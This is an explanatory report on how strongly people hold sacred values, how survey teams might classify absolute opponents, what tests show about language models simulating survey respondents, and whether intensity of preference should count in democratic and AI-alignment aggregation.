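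In an experiment at the University of Zurich, 84 students each made one taboo, one tragic and one routine choice. In one taboo case, the head of a flood-damaged village could pay for flood protection or for a prettier village square. In the tragic version, the alternative to flood protection was a training project for unemployed teenagers. The routine choice was between a job with higher pay and one with longer holidays. The students found the taboo choices easiest, with an average difficulty of 2.34 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.89 for the routine choice and 5.25 for the tragic choices. But they found the taboo choices slightly more unpleasant than the routine one, rating their negative feelings at 3.28 for taboo, 2.90 for routine and 4.75 for tragic choices.

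In a second experiment, 130 students rated how sacred each option was before they knew they would have to choose. They rated five statements, such as that the matter was one "that we should not sacrifice, no matter what the benefits". The order of difficulty was the same, at 3.11, 3.77 and 4.64. This time, the difference in feelings between taboo and routine choices was too small to be statistically reliable.

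These results fit the idea that a sacred value works as a rule that settles a choice quickly. But they would also fit people who weigh everything up and care far more about floods than about paving, because both theories predict an easy choice when one side matters much more and a hard choice when both matter a lot. The experiments are better evidence against using hesitation to judge how committed people are. If difficult choices take longer, a method that infers strength of preference from response times, like the one Kaufmann and colleagues tested on chatbot preferences, would score someone torn between two sacred values as hardly caring about either.

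Forced choices between two protected values also show that "no matter how great the benefits" has limits for many people. Baron and Leshner asked 52 people to imagine being US president and having to cut one of two government programmes, such as famine relief and the protection of endangered species. When both programmes involved protected values, people saw nothing immoral in cutting either one in 66% of cases and called both cuts wrong in only 7%. In 23%, they said that such choices can always be avoided, about twice as often as when neither value was protected. The study defined protected values broadly, so some of these people may have had milder commitments than Eva's.

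### Refusals that weaken under questioning

Baron and Leshner suspected that many refusals are careless generalisations. People may agree that nothing could justify clearing a rainforest without having considered a benefit as large as a cure for malaria. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 actions to 50 students, who called 57% of them unacceptable however great the benefits. The interviewer then asked for a benefit that would change their minds. The students could think of one for 53% of these absolute answers, but withdrew only 10% of all the absolute answers.

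The choice of options had a larger effect. When 50 other people could also answer that an action was unacceptable as a general rule but with exceptions, they chose that answer 28% of the time, and "cannot imagine any situations" fell from 57% to 38%. The samples and lists of actions differed somewhat, so the drop is only a rough guide, but it suggests that many people counted as absolute on a two-option question would choose a milder answer if they could.

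In another, properly controlled experiment, people answered questions about eight actions, tried to think of benefits that would justify some of them, and answered again. Among those who did this for half the actions, absolute answers fell from 48% to 34% on the actions they had thought about and stayed at 46% to 47% on the rest. In a separate experiment with more answer options, the overall share of absolute answers fell only from 57% to 54%, partly because some answers that nobody had challenged became absolute the second time.

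The most damaging evidence concerns small risks, because it bears directly on continuity. Baron and Leshner asked 49 people whether a regulator should approve a genetically engineered wheat with possible harms, such as a rare fatal allergy or the extinction of a wild plant. Some answered that it would be acceptable only if there was no harm. Yet when the benefit was certain, they approved the wheat in 43% of such cases if the chance of harm was 1 in 10 million, and in about 8% if it was 1 in 10. In cases where people had not given this absolute answer, the figures were 86% and 34%. By the earlier formula, someone who accepts a risk of 1 in 10 million but refuses 1 in 1,000 places a finite value on the harm, somewhere between 999 and about 10 million times the benefit.

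Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held". They acknowledge that people may instead be treating a tiny probability as zero, which would be a mistake about risk and not a willingness to trade the value away. But in a follow-up experiment with 52 people, the number of violations mattered as well as their probability, and the number mattered about as much for protected values as for others. Rounding small probabilities down to zero doesn't easily explain that result.

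Still, in the controlled experiment, people who had given an absolute answer and then looked for a justifying benefit kept that answer in 34 of 51 cases. In 18 of those they couldn't think of any benefit that would justify the loss, and in the other 16 they named one but didn't change their answer. Most of the benefits named were also of the same kind as the loss, such as saving several species by sacrificing one. A person who would accept that exchange might still refuse any amount of money, and that refusal matters most for a price or a tax.

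The topics may matter too. Lead pipes and dolphin-safe tuna were probably remote from most of these respondents' lives, and people probably have better-rehearsed views on a conflict they live in. The very high refusal rates among young Palestinians suggest this, but Sheikh and colleagues did not ask them to look for counterexamples or consider small concessions. A changed answer also does not prove that the original was insincere. The experiments measured the change immediately, and someone whom an interviewer has talked out of a principle may well return to it the next day.

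The evidence supports counting some people as absolute, but not everyone who ticks the box.

### Classifying a respondent

There is no standard instrument for this. Neria (2015), in *Re-specifying the Sacred Values Scale*, notes that no scale for sacred values had come into wide use, and offers one with 35 statements. That is too many to add to every question in an opinion survey. Such a scale also measures *how* sacred a value is, so researchers still have to choose a cut-off. A survey team that only needs to separate absolute opponents from everyone else could do so in four steps, shown here using the example of paid kidney donation again.

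1. **Ask for the view, and check that the respondent understands it.** The interviewer describes the policy, asks whether the law should allow it, and asks how clear the description was. This guards against counting confusion as principle. Lim and Baron discarded answers from anyone who wasn't sure what an action meant.

2. **Offer a refusal alongside milder answers.** The respondent can have no objection, accept payment if the benefits are great enough, reject it as a rule but allow exceptions, or reject it however great the benefits. The question should say that benefits include lives saved as well as money. The third answer catches people whom a cruder question would push into the fourth, and the mention of lives catches those who are only refusing cash.

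3. **Probe the answer.** The interviewer asks everyone, not just those who refused, to name a benefit that would be enough. Those who refused then consider two cases: payment that would end the waiting list, and a law that carried a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a single paid donation. Finally they hear their first answer again and may keep or change it. This guards against unreflective refusals. Asking everyone also helps to find people who chose a milder answer but can't name any acceptable benefit, although Baron and Leshner found only one such case in 60. To limit pressure, the interviewer should say that keeping an answer is as welcome as changing it. Respondents who reject the first case but accept the second need a category of their own, since they may be weighing the risk or merely ignoring it.

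4. **Repeat the second step a few weeks later, without the probe and with the surrounding questions in a different order.** This guards against passing moods, answers given to please the interviewer, and effects of the questionnaire itself. In a test with 56 Americans, Sheikh and colleagues found that people refused to trade on an average of 15.9 statements out of 20 if they had just answered questions about religion, and on 13.5 if those questions came afterwards.

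The team would count as absolute only the people who still refuse after the probe and refuse again at the second interview. This rule can miss people who really are absolute. Suppose 20% of a population is absolute, and on each occasion one person in ten gives the wrong answer at random. With a single interview, the team would count 26% as absolute, because mistaken refusals from the other 80% outnumber the absolute people it misses. Requiring two refusals would lower the count to 17%, since it removes nearly all the mistaken refusals but also loses about a fifth of the people who really are absolute. If the team publishes both figures, a benchmark designer can check whether a model's score depends on which one is used.

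## What tests show about intensity in language models' answers

When a language model matches a population, its probabilities reproduce the share of people who give each answer, not how strongly they feel. Suppose 95% of a town would like the library to open ten minutes earlier, but hardly any of them would notice if it didn't. A model that matches the town puts 95% of its probability on yes, and that high figure doesn't indicate strong conviction.

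### What a lopsided answer reflects

A model's lopsided answer can be far from the public's views. When Durmus and colleagues had a model answer as a Russian about sex between unmarried adults, it put 73.9% of its probability on "morally unacceptable" and only 0.5% on "morally acceptable". More Russians chose "acceptable" (42.1%) than "unacceptable" (about 31%).

The model also wrote an explanation, which cited conservative family values and Orthodox Christian morality and concluded that "most Russians" would find such sex unacceptable. This is a claim about how common the view is, and it is false. Someone who took 73.9% as a measure of intensity would conclude that Russians feel strongly about the subject, but the survey question did not measure how strongly they feel.

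Durmus and colleagues note that models trained on human feedback tend to spread their probability less evenly over multiple-choice options than models without that training. They also tend to be less well calibrated, meaning their probabilities are a poorer guide to how often they are right. A change in training could therefore raise the probability a model gives an answer from 60% to 95%, even if the population's opinions stayed the same.

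Giving the same answer repeatedly is not good evidence of conviction. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 people had answered two questions about vaccines in the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey. Each model received each person's profile ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash gave almost the same predictions every time, with agreement of at least 0.97 on a measure where 1 is perfect. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted that 34% of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, and only 4% did. The researchers also set a low temperature, which encourages repetition.

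A better sign of firmness would be an answer that stays the same when the question changes form, since people who see a view as moral tend to give steadier answers. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, tested this stability with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 political statements. They gave it to eight open models in 300 configurations that varied the language, instructions, answer format and order of options, among other things. They separated the variation in a model's answers to a fixed prompt from the variation between prompts.

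A model can be confident in its answer to one prompt and still give a different answer when the format changes. Suppose a model puts 95% on "agree" when the options have letters and 95% on "disagree" when they have numbers. Anyone who saw only one of the prompts would think the model was very sure. In the study, the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format all significantly affected the models' measured political positions. Most of them leaned left on economics and libertarian on social questions, but how far they leaned depended on how the researchers asked.

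### Accurate shares, flattened countries

A model with a good match score may still fail to capture a population in other ways. The score compares each simulated country with the real one, and researchers average the results over countries. This average can favour a method that makes all countries alike.

Suppose 70% of people in one country agree with a statement and 50% do in another. A cautious method gives 60% for both, while a method that exaggerates gives 85% and 35%. The cautious method gets the better score because each of its estimates is off by 10 percentage points rather than 15. But it removes the 20-point difference between the countries, which the other method stretches to 50 points.

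Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, built a measure to detect both errors. For each question they average the countries' opinion distributions and calculate how far each country lies from that average, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. They do this for the simulated countries and for the real ones, and divide the simulated figure by the real one:

preservation = average divergence among simulated countries / average divergence among real countries

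A result of 100% means the simulated countries differ from one another as much as the real ones do. Lower figures mean the simulation understates those differences, and higher figures mean it exaggerates them.

One study tested four open models on six questions from the World Values Survey, for six countries including Kenya, Germany and India, and on a personality questionnaire for three countries. For each of the eight combinations of model and questionnaire, it simulated 300 people per country by three methods. The first gave the model only the person's country. The second assigned one-line descriptions of invented people to the country and expanded them into profiles. The third and most detailed drew beliefs, habits and personal circumstances from a fixed list of attributes. The World Values Survey results for Qwen3.5-27B, the largest of the models, are typical.

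| How the researchers described the simulated people | Error against each country's real shares (Jensen–Shannon divergence, lower is better) | Differences between countries preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Country only | 0.247 | 439% |
| Expanded one-line descriptions | 0.123 | 61% |
| Detailed attributes from a fixed list | 0.085 | 27% |

The detailed method matched the survey answers most closely in six of the eight combinations by Jensen–Shannon divergence and in seven by Wasserstein distance. It also reduced the differences between countries the most in all eight, preserving between 14% and 59% of the real differences. A researcher who chose a method by its match score would usually have picked the one that made answers from countries such as Kenya and Germany most alike.

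Another experiment shows how little such flattening adds to the error score. Chae and colleagues started with the real survey shares and moved each country a fifth of the way towards the average, which left 62% of the differences between countries on the World Values Survey questions. This created an error only 0.5% as large as the typical error in the models' simulations. When they made all six countries identical, the error was still only 9.3% of the typical one, so losing every national difference barely changes a score dominated by much larger mistakes.

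The detailed method may have done badly because it used the same list of attributes for every country. A version with local attributes might flatten the differences between countries less. The measure also doesn't capture the direction of those differences, so the result could stay the same if Kenya and Germany swapped positions relative to the average.

### Simulated people who don't behave like people

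Even when a panel of simulated people reproduces the published shares, asking each of them how important the issue is gives the joint distribution of views and intensity only if they resemble real people individually.

Matching the share of people who choose each answer doesn't establish that a model is simulating those people, as Doudkin (2026) showed in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*. Doudkin, who works at Minds AI Labs, had models answer as up to 500 invented people, each described by four traits such as age and region. The main comparisons used three questions on which people could tick several options. Americans answered two, about the media they use and recent events in their lives, and Germans answered one about political issues.

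Doudkin also asked the same models directly, without simulating people, what percentage of the population would tick each option. The direct question was off by an average of 6.27 percentage points per option, compared with 12.39 for the panels, and did better in all nine comparisons. The panels improved when each simulated person gave a probability for every option instead of choosing. With this change and an adjustment for the German question, which allowed at most two answers, the panels' average error fell to 5.34 points, and they beat the direct question in four of the nine comparisons. Doudkin argues that a good match with published shares is no evidence that a panel simulates anyone, because a method with no respondents can match them about as well.

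When simulated people had to choose an answer, 66 of 128 options went unchosen, counting each option separately for each model. For two of the five models, nobody in the panel had been to an emergency room, compared with 22.1% of real Americans. For two of the three models that answered the German question, nobody named immigration, though 23% of Germans did. A panel can miss an uncommon answer and still have a fairly low average error, just as a model can leave out every absolute opponent of abortion and lose little of its match score.

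The German question comes a little closer to measuring intensity than most survey questions, because people could name only two issues and had to choose the ones that mattered to them. But naming immigration doesn't show whether someone wanted more of it or less, or what they would give up to get it.

Models can also get the relationships between answers wrong. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) used a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees responded to 68 statements about change at work, their engagement and their performance. They gave 37 models the profiles of real respondents and had the models fill in the questionnaire. They then scored the results from 0 to 1 on several properties at once, including how answers to different statements were related.

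The best model scored 0.81. A purely statistical program scored 0.82 by copying the spread of other respondents' answers and the correlations between them. The real answers of the people the models were imitating scored 0.89. The models usually got the direction of relationships right, but they also invented relationships. The researchers looked at seven chains of influence, in which one attitude affects a second, which then affects a third, that were absent from the human data. The models' answers showed statistically significant effects in four.

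This matters for anyone who hopes to use simulated respondents to estimate the joint distribution of views and their importance. The simulated opponents of a policy might rate it as more important than the supporters do because that makes a plausible story. On gun permits, supporters reported stronger feelings, while opponents did more of the letter-writing and donating. A simulation that relied on the familiar story of passionate gun owners could wrongly show opponents reporting the stronger feelings.

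All three studies show limits of matching the share of people who give each answer, but none measured intensity. A simulation can understate the differences between countries, or include no one who has been to an emergency room, however strongly real people hold their views. Testing intensity would have required asking people how strongly they held particular views and checking whether the models reproduced their answers.

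### Too little disagreement

Simulated respondents often agree with one another more than real people do. Courtney Kennedy, who oversees methods at Pew Research Center, says in the center's *Q&A* on AI and polling that studies have found that AI estimates understate disagreement in public opinion and stereotype groups of people.

Pew has since published its own test of "digital twins", which are simulated respondents built from profile information. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) concludes that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially prone to error for Republicans and Black adults. A companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), reports that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal. Many real people may therefore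 reject an answer that looks nearly universal in a synthetic survey, and its apparent popularity is even weaker evidence that those who do give it hold it firmly.

Studies that compare averages can easily miss this weakness. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT adopt the profiles of various people and rate how warmly they felt towards 11 social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to those in a major American election survey, but later researchers cite the study as evidence that simulated answers vary less than human ones.

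The cleanest evidence comes from a Baltimore study in which the model could not have memorised the answers it was predicting. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) built one simulated respondent for each of 1,271 people in a 2025 local survey. GPT-4.1 received each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions, then answered 22 questions that were new in 2026. The researchers registered these predictions in July 2026, before the new survey of 1,161 people began.

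The simulation was good at predicting which questions would get high or low average answers. The rank correlation between its order of the questions and the real order was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was also good at predicting which questions would divide city residents from those in the surrounding county, with a correlation of 0.88.

It did much worse at predicting how much people would disagree. The simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the real answers, on a scale where the largest possible variance is 0.25. The simulation also didn't reliably identify which questions would divide people most (the correlation was only 0.31). Chance variation in the sample can't explain this, because two random halves of the real respondents gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. A lack of information about the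 respondents probably doesn't explain it either, because the model had many of their earlier answers. Further training on the 2025 survey raised the correlation to 0.44, but the model still underestimated the variance.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found a similar narrowing within each simulated person. They measured how much each respondent's answers varied between statements on questionnaires about work performance and attitudes to change, which used five-point scales. The standard deviation was 1.19 for real employees and 0.79 for simulated ones, so the simulated employees would show less of the contrast between statements people feel strongly about and statements they care little about.

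### Too much disagreement, and too few neutral answers

Language models can understate or overstate how much opinions vary. In the vaccine study, Huang and Lee divided the variance of each model's predictions by the variance of the real answers, so a ratio below 1 means the predictions varied too little. On whether vaccines are safe, the ratio was 0.26 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.91 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. An ordinary statistical model using the same six facts about each person got 0.71, so some narrowing is normal when predicting individuals' answers from a few traits.

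About 26% of the real respondents neither agreed nor disagreed that vaccines are safe. All three language models predicted that answer far too rarely: GPT-5.4-mini for nobody, Gemini 3 Flash for 1% of respondents and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 5%. The simulations therefore make the public look more committed than it is.

GPT-5.4-mini also erred in opposite directions on the two questions. It predicted that 68% of people would strongly agree that vaccines are safe, roughly twice the real share implied by the published averages. On confidence in the federal government's oversight of COVID-19 vaccine safety, it predicted that 5% would choose the top category and 86% the middle one, but 43% of people actually chose the top. A researcher therefore couldn't correct its answers by making them all milder or all stronger.

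### Asking for the spread directly

Some of the missing disagreement may be due to how researchers ask. Asking a model for percentages often gives a better match than sampling its answers. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to moral questions in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They recruited 727 people, representative of the United States by age, gender and ethnicity, to judge 144 short scenarios on a scale from −4, "extremely immoral", to +4, "extremely moral". They also used 38 questions on family and gender roles from surveys in 32 countries.

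One study compared five ways of getting a distribution of answers from a model. Two were already in use: counting the model's answers to a repeated question, and asking it what proportion of people would give each answer. The third asked the model for the average and standard deviation of people's answers, then used them to draw a bell-shaped curve cut off at the ends of the scale. The fourth extended this by letting the model report that opinion had two peaks. The fifth averaged the stated proportions with the bell-shaped curve.

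Asking models for proportions and standard deviations recovered the range of human judgements better than the common methods did. Models also predicted fairly well how much people would disagree, although they were poor at estimating their own errors. This is good evidence that models have some information about how divided people are.

Summarizing opinion with a bell curve is risky on contested subjects. Suppose half a population rates an act at −4 and the other half at +4. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 4. A single bell curve with those figures, cut off at the ends of the scale, peaks at 0, a rating nobody gave. Researchers studying entrenched moral disputes would do better to ask the model what proportion of people would give each rating, or to let it report two peaks.

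Even if a model predicted the proportions on this scale perfectly, it would show only how extreme people's views are, not how strongly they hold them. Researchers could study intensity by asking a model what share of opponents would refuse any trade-off and comparing its answer with a survey of people. Success at predicting the spread of moral ratings is a reason to try this, but it doesn't guarantee that a model would predict these refusals accurately.

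### Extremity and direction on a political compass

Political tests of models often combine the side a model takes with how extreme its answers are. The Political Compass Test has four options for each statement, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and turns the answers into two coordinates between −10 and +10, one for economics (left to right) and one for social questions (libertarian to authoritarian).

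The test's scoring formula is secret, so Debevc and colleagues submitted 372 random sets of answers to its website and worked out the formula from the results. In their reconstruction, 18 statements affect the economic coordinate, 43 affect the social one and one affects neither. Changing an answer from one end of the scale to the other shifts the economic coordinate by an average of 1.11 points for an economic statement and the social coordinate by an average of 0.47 for a social statement.

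Because the formula adds up the answers, strong views on opposite sides cancel out. In a simplified version with 18 equally weighted statements, a strong answer counts for 2 and a mild one for 1, and left-wing answers get negative scores.

| Model's answers | Coordinate | Average extremity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 strong left-wing, 9 strong right-wing | 0 | 2 |
| 9 mild left-wing, 9 mild right-wing | 0 | 1 |
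| 18 mild left-wing | −18 | 1 |
| 9 strong left-wing, 9 mild right-wing | −9 | 1.5 |

The models in the top two rows appear at the same central point, although one gives only strong answers and the other only mild ones. To tell them apart, researchers have to score direction and extremity separately. This matters when they instruct a model to answer as a centrist, as Debevc and colleagues did in one of their experiments. Researchers can't tell from the coordinate alone whether a model moved to the centre by softening its answers without changing sides, or by changing sides on some statements while remaining as extreme as before.

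A model can also score near the centre without responding to the politics of the questions. The researchers rearranged the options so that random guessing, or always choosing the first option listed, averages out to zero. They therefore warn that a position near the centre doesn't prove centrism, particularly for the smallest models. Always choosing "agree" can instead push a model towards an edge, because agreement has a political meaning in the questionnaire.

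Instructions did not always change the direction of models' answers either. When Debevc and colleagues told models to answer as left-wing authoritarians, most did not move towards the authoritarian end of the social scale. Larger models' answers generally differed more between political roles.

Even separate scores for direction and extremity would leave intensity out, since people can hold a moderate position firmly or loosely.

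### Ranking how strongly a text expresses a value

Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring intensity in *VALUEFLOW*. They measure how strongly a text supports or opposes a value such as benevolence, fairness or freedom of expression. They want developers to be able to ask a model for a response that expresses a value at a chosen strength, and then check whether it does.

Kim and colleagues found that the obvious test of intensity, having another language model rate the text from −10 to 10, gives unreliable results. They had several models rate 10,000 texts for each of a set of basic human values, and compared this method with one in which models only rank texts against one another.

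| Test | Direct ratings | Scores from rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Average variance between models' scores for the same text | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts scored as supporting a value by one model and opposing it by another | 48% | 29% |
| Average change in score when the prompt was reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on whether a text supports or opposes a value | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts ranks higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

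The ranking method works in four steps.

1. The researchers collect about 10,000 texts for a value, including texts that support it and texts that oppose it.
2. A language model compares the texts, usually two at a time, and decides which expresses the value more strongly.
3. A statistical formula finds the set of scores that best explains all the comparisons, and the researchers rescale these scores to run from −10 to 10. The scored texts then serve as reference points, or *anchors*.
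4. To score a new response, a model ranks it against a selection of anchors. A response that ranks just above an anchor with a score of 4 and just below one with a score of 6 gets a score of about 5.

The formula for pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, so the gap between two texts' scores depends on how consistently the judges rank one above the other. Whitfill and Slocum's objection about spelling mistakes applies here too, because if nearly all the judges agree that one text is very slightly stronger, the formula will place the two far apart.

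The human labels are a reasonable check on whether scores point in the right direction and put texts in a sensible order, but they are weaker evidence that the distances on the scale are right. For example, a sentence about someone who wants to impress his parents in a baseball game is labelled "Achievement (+)". The label shows that the sentence supports achievement, but not whether the score should be 3 or 7. Kim and colleagues also ran a human evaluation in which the ranking method beat direct ratings in up to 79% of comparisons. Still, the 29% in the table means that the judge models often disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed a value.

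The researchers used the method to test how well ten models could express values at a requested strength. Strengthening and weakening a value did not work equally well, and when the researchers requested several values at once, the strong ones tended to dominate. They also built value profiles of groups of people and used them to predict answers in OpinionQA. This raised the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-4 on questions about groups defined by religion from 44.5% to 57.4%. Knowing how strongly people hold values may therefore help predict which answers they choose, but the test did not check whether the model had the strength right.

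Kim and colleagues fit the formula to one value at a time, so each value has its own scale. A text that scores 8 for tradition and 5 for benevolence doesn't necessarily put tradition first, because each score only ranks the text against others about the same value. The scores therefore can't show which value a writer would sacrifice for the other, and a council needs to know that when it has to choose between old trees and a new clinic.

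The method also scores wording, and people differ in how they express themselves. Suppose Dov and Eva both write to the council about the lime trees. Dov sends three pages on memory, beauty and the duty to protect what earlier generations planted. Eva writes, "Please leave the trees alone." A judge ranking the letters by how strongly they express tradition would probably put Dov's far above Eva's, although he would give up the trees for a large enough offer and she would not. If Eva wrote instead that nothing could ever justify felling them, her letter might get a 10, but so could a passionate letter from someone who would accept such an offer.

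## Deciding whether intensity should count

Whether a match score needs to include intensity depends on what people use it for. A researcher who wants to predict how many Kenyans will tick "agree" on next month's survey needs only the share of people who chose each answer, as long as the wording stays the same and nothing changes people's minds in between.

A developer may instead claim that a model represents a population's values. Valuing something partly means being willing to give up other things for it, so this claim covers both which views people hold and how strongly they hold them. In countries X and Y, equal shares oppose paid kidney donation but very different shares would never accept it, so a single description of the two countries' values would be wrong about at least one of them. The developer therefore needs the joint distribution of answers and intensity, or should claim only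 that the model matches the answer shares on a list of questions. According to Imai and colleagues, existing methods for handling diverse preferences generally assume all preferences are equally strong.

Other people want to use the score to choose how a system should act. Wu and Bodhwani point out that representing people's differences doesn't determine what to do about them, so even a complete description of a population isn't enough. Suppose two friends ask a chatbot to pick a film. They rate one film 9 and 2, and the other 5 and 5. Adding the ratings favours the first film, 11 to 10, but protecting the less satisfied friend favours the second, whose lowest rating is 5 rather than 2. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) distinguishes knowing the ratings from choosing a rule for combining them, and from having the authority to choose that rule. If nobody has specified a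 rule and the chatbot names one film, it has in effect chosen a rule for the friends.

Developers make the same kind of choice when they train a model on human feedback. Paid workers disagree about which response is better, and *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that the standard method resolves their disagreements only implicitly. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to settling real conflicts of value by majority vote or averaging. It also points out that the data only record which response somebody clicked, and that what people prefer doesn't establish what a system ought to do.

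### An intense minority and an indifferent majority

Political theorists have argued for decades about whether intensity should count. In *A Preface to Democratic Theory* (1956), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked what should happen when a minority cares passionately about an issue and the majority barely cares. He thought that probably nobody would defend majority rule in every such case. According to Hill (2022), in *A Theory of Intensity, Electoral Competition, and Costly Political Action*, Dahl also blamed the American Civil War on intense preferences about the western lands. But he doubted that any voting procedure could let intense minorities win only when they should, partly because intensity is hard to observe.

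Kendall and Carey (1968), in *The "Intensity" Problem and Democratic Theory*, replied with a story about two couples at a dinner party deciding how to spend the evening. Three of them have only mild preferences, but Mr. Smith is exhausted and badly wants to sit and chat. Kendall and Carey deny that a strong preference should win just because it is strong, whereas some theorists think Mr. Smith should obviously get his way because that is fairer and less likely to cause a quarrel. They also complain that Dahl relied on the value of stability to justify departing from majority rule and gave no ethical reason.

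The two approaches can conflict. Suppose 100 residents of a town vote on whether to cut down its lime trees for parking, and each rates from 0 to 10 how much the result matters to them.

| Side | Residents | Rating from each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell the trees | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Keep the trees | 40 | 6 | 240 |

Counting heads fells the trees, and adding the ratings saves them. In general, adding lets the minority win when

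minority's average rating / majority's average rating > size of majority / size of minority

Here the minority's average rating is three times the majority's, while the majority is only 1.5 times as large, so weighting by intensity favors the minority. A minority of 10 would have to care more than nine times as much, on average, to outweigh the other 90. If both sides care equally on average, weighting by intensity gives the same result as counting people, so majority rule is a sensible default when nobody knows how strongly people feel.

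The conflict also occurs with real voters. Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, asked Californians about four proposed ballot measures and had each person divide 100 points among the measures according to how important each was to them. One measure would have made police check the immigration status of people who broke the law and report undocumented immigrants. In a group of 306 people, 129 opposed it and 125 supported it, but the supporters gave it 4,340 points and the opponents 3,468. In a second group, of 313 people, the opponents had both more people and more points.

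Even in the first group, the choice of measure mattered. Each person could add a bonus vote on one of the four proposals, and 52 opponents used theirs on immigration, compared with 45 supporters. Supporters seem to have cared more than opponents judging by the points, but slightly less judging by the bonus votes. Casella and Sanchez think this difference may just be noise.

### Why count intensity at all

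The main argument for counting intensity is that ignoring it can leave people worse off overall. In the town vote, 60 people gain a small convenience and 40 lose something they care a lot about.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how large such losses can be when developers train a model only on choices between responses. They define *distortion* as the average benefit that users could get from the best possible model, divided by the average benefit they get from the trained one, in the worst case. In their analysis, users choose between responses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, and *β* is how sharply their choices follow the benefits. If each user makes only one comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

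(*β* / 2) · (1 + e^−*β*) / (1 − e^−*β*)

With a *β* of 5, that is about 2.5. So for any method, there is some population whose members get only about 40% of the benefit they could have had, no matter how many of them give feedback.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method, can do far worse, with a distortion that grows exponentially with *β* when the model has to stay close to its starting point. Nash Learning from Human Feedback, which looks for the mix of responses that does best against any rival mix, comes close to the lower limit. Developers can therefore avoid some of the loss by using a better voting rule, without measuring intensity. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how much real users lose.

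Knowing in advance how strongly people hold their views can also help a government avoid some conflicts, because people who lose badly on something they care about may stop cooperating.

### Exaggeration

If a council adds up ratings, residents have a reason to exaggerate. Someone who mildly prefers parking does best by writing 10. If everybody does this, the totals are 600 and 400, which only reflect how many people are on each side. If only one side does it, that side gains influence by being dishonest. A yes/no majority vote doesn't have this problem, because voting against your real preference can't help you.

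That advantage disappears with three or more options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes a theorem by Gibbard and Satterthwaite about rules that always pick a single winner, however people rank the options. If at least three options can win and no one person dictates the result, somebody can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. Exaggeration is therefore a reason to choose the rule carefully, but a weak reason to ignore intensity altogether.

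A fixed budget of votes limits exaggeration. Another check is whether people will make sacrifices for their views. Hill models an election in which candidates know which side voters are on but not how much they care. Voters who care intensely may attend rallies or give money to show it, and candidates sometimes respond by proposing the minority's policy. This can leave the electorate better off overall if the minority feels strongly enough. But like stated prices, these signals favour people with more money, and they also favour people with more free time.

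Survey respondents today have little reason to exaggerate their views to influence a language model. They would have a reason if developers announced that stronger answers would change how a widely used system behaves, and campaign groups could then tell their members to tick "extremely important" every time. Santurkar and colleagues advise using OpinionQA as a probe, not a target, and this advice would apply even more to a dataset of intensity ratings.

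### One person's 9 and another's

Even honest ratings may not be comparable. A cheerful resident may write 9 for anything pleasant, while a reserved one keeps 9 for disasters. Tripling all of one person's ratings leaves their priorities the same but can change the total. If the 60 residents who want parking are reserved people whose 2 means what others mean by 6, their total should be 360, which is higher than the total for the trees.

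The usual remedy is to give everyone the same range or the same budget. This produces a definite total, but it requires deciding, without evidence, that each person's full range counts equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems with a common version, which treats everyone's best outcome as equally good and everyone's worst as equally bad. People with expensive tastes can need far more than others to be equally satisfied, and people who have adapted to hardship may ask for very little. A resident who has never had a doctor nearby might give a new clinic a low rating because they are used to living without one.

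Casella and Sanchez accept that the problem of comparing intensities between people "has no fully satisfactory answer", but they endorse Dahl's view that "we must guess intelligently about such things". That seems right when the difference is large. A town can judge that losing a home matters more than a longer walk from the car without measuring both in a common unit. But in the first California group, supporters of the immigration measure gave it an average of 35 points and opponents gave it 27. That gap is too small to justify overruling a majority, even a majority of four.

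### Equality and fanaticism

Adding intensities may also seem to violate political equality, because when 40 residents defeat 60, each of the 40 appears to count for more than one person. Dahl gave equality a central place in his later work. Democracy Paradox's *Robert Dahl* (2019), a review of that work, quotes him as saying that only political equality justifies majority rule.

Someone who thinks intensity should count can reply that citizens are equal if they have the same influence across all decisions, even if some have more influence over a particular one. Casella and Sanchez tested two voting systems based on this idea, one with a bonus vote and the other a simplified form of quadratic voting. They simulated thousands of electorates by drawing repeatedly from their respondents. A minority won at least one of the four measures in roughly a third of the simulations. Average welfare,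 measured by the points people had assigned, was higher than under majority rule, but the differences were not statistically significant. People's success on the issues they cared about also became more equal.

Minority victories can also do harm. When the researchers ran simulations with the votes people had actually cast, total welfare fell in 28% of the simulated electorates where a minority won something with the bonus vote, and in 36% of those where one did with quadratic voting. Equal budgets also make people equal only across the issues on the list, so whoever writes the list has a good deal of power.

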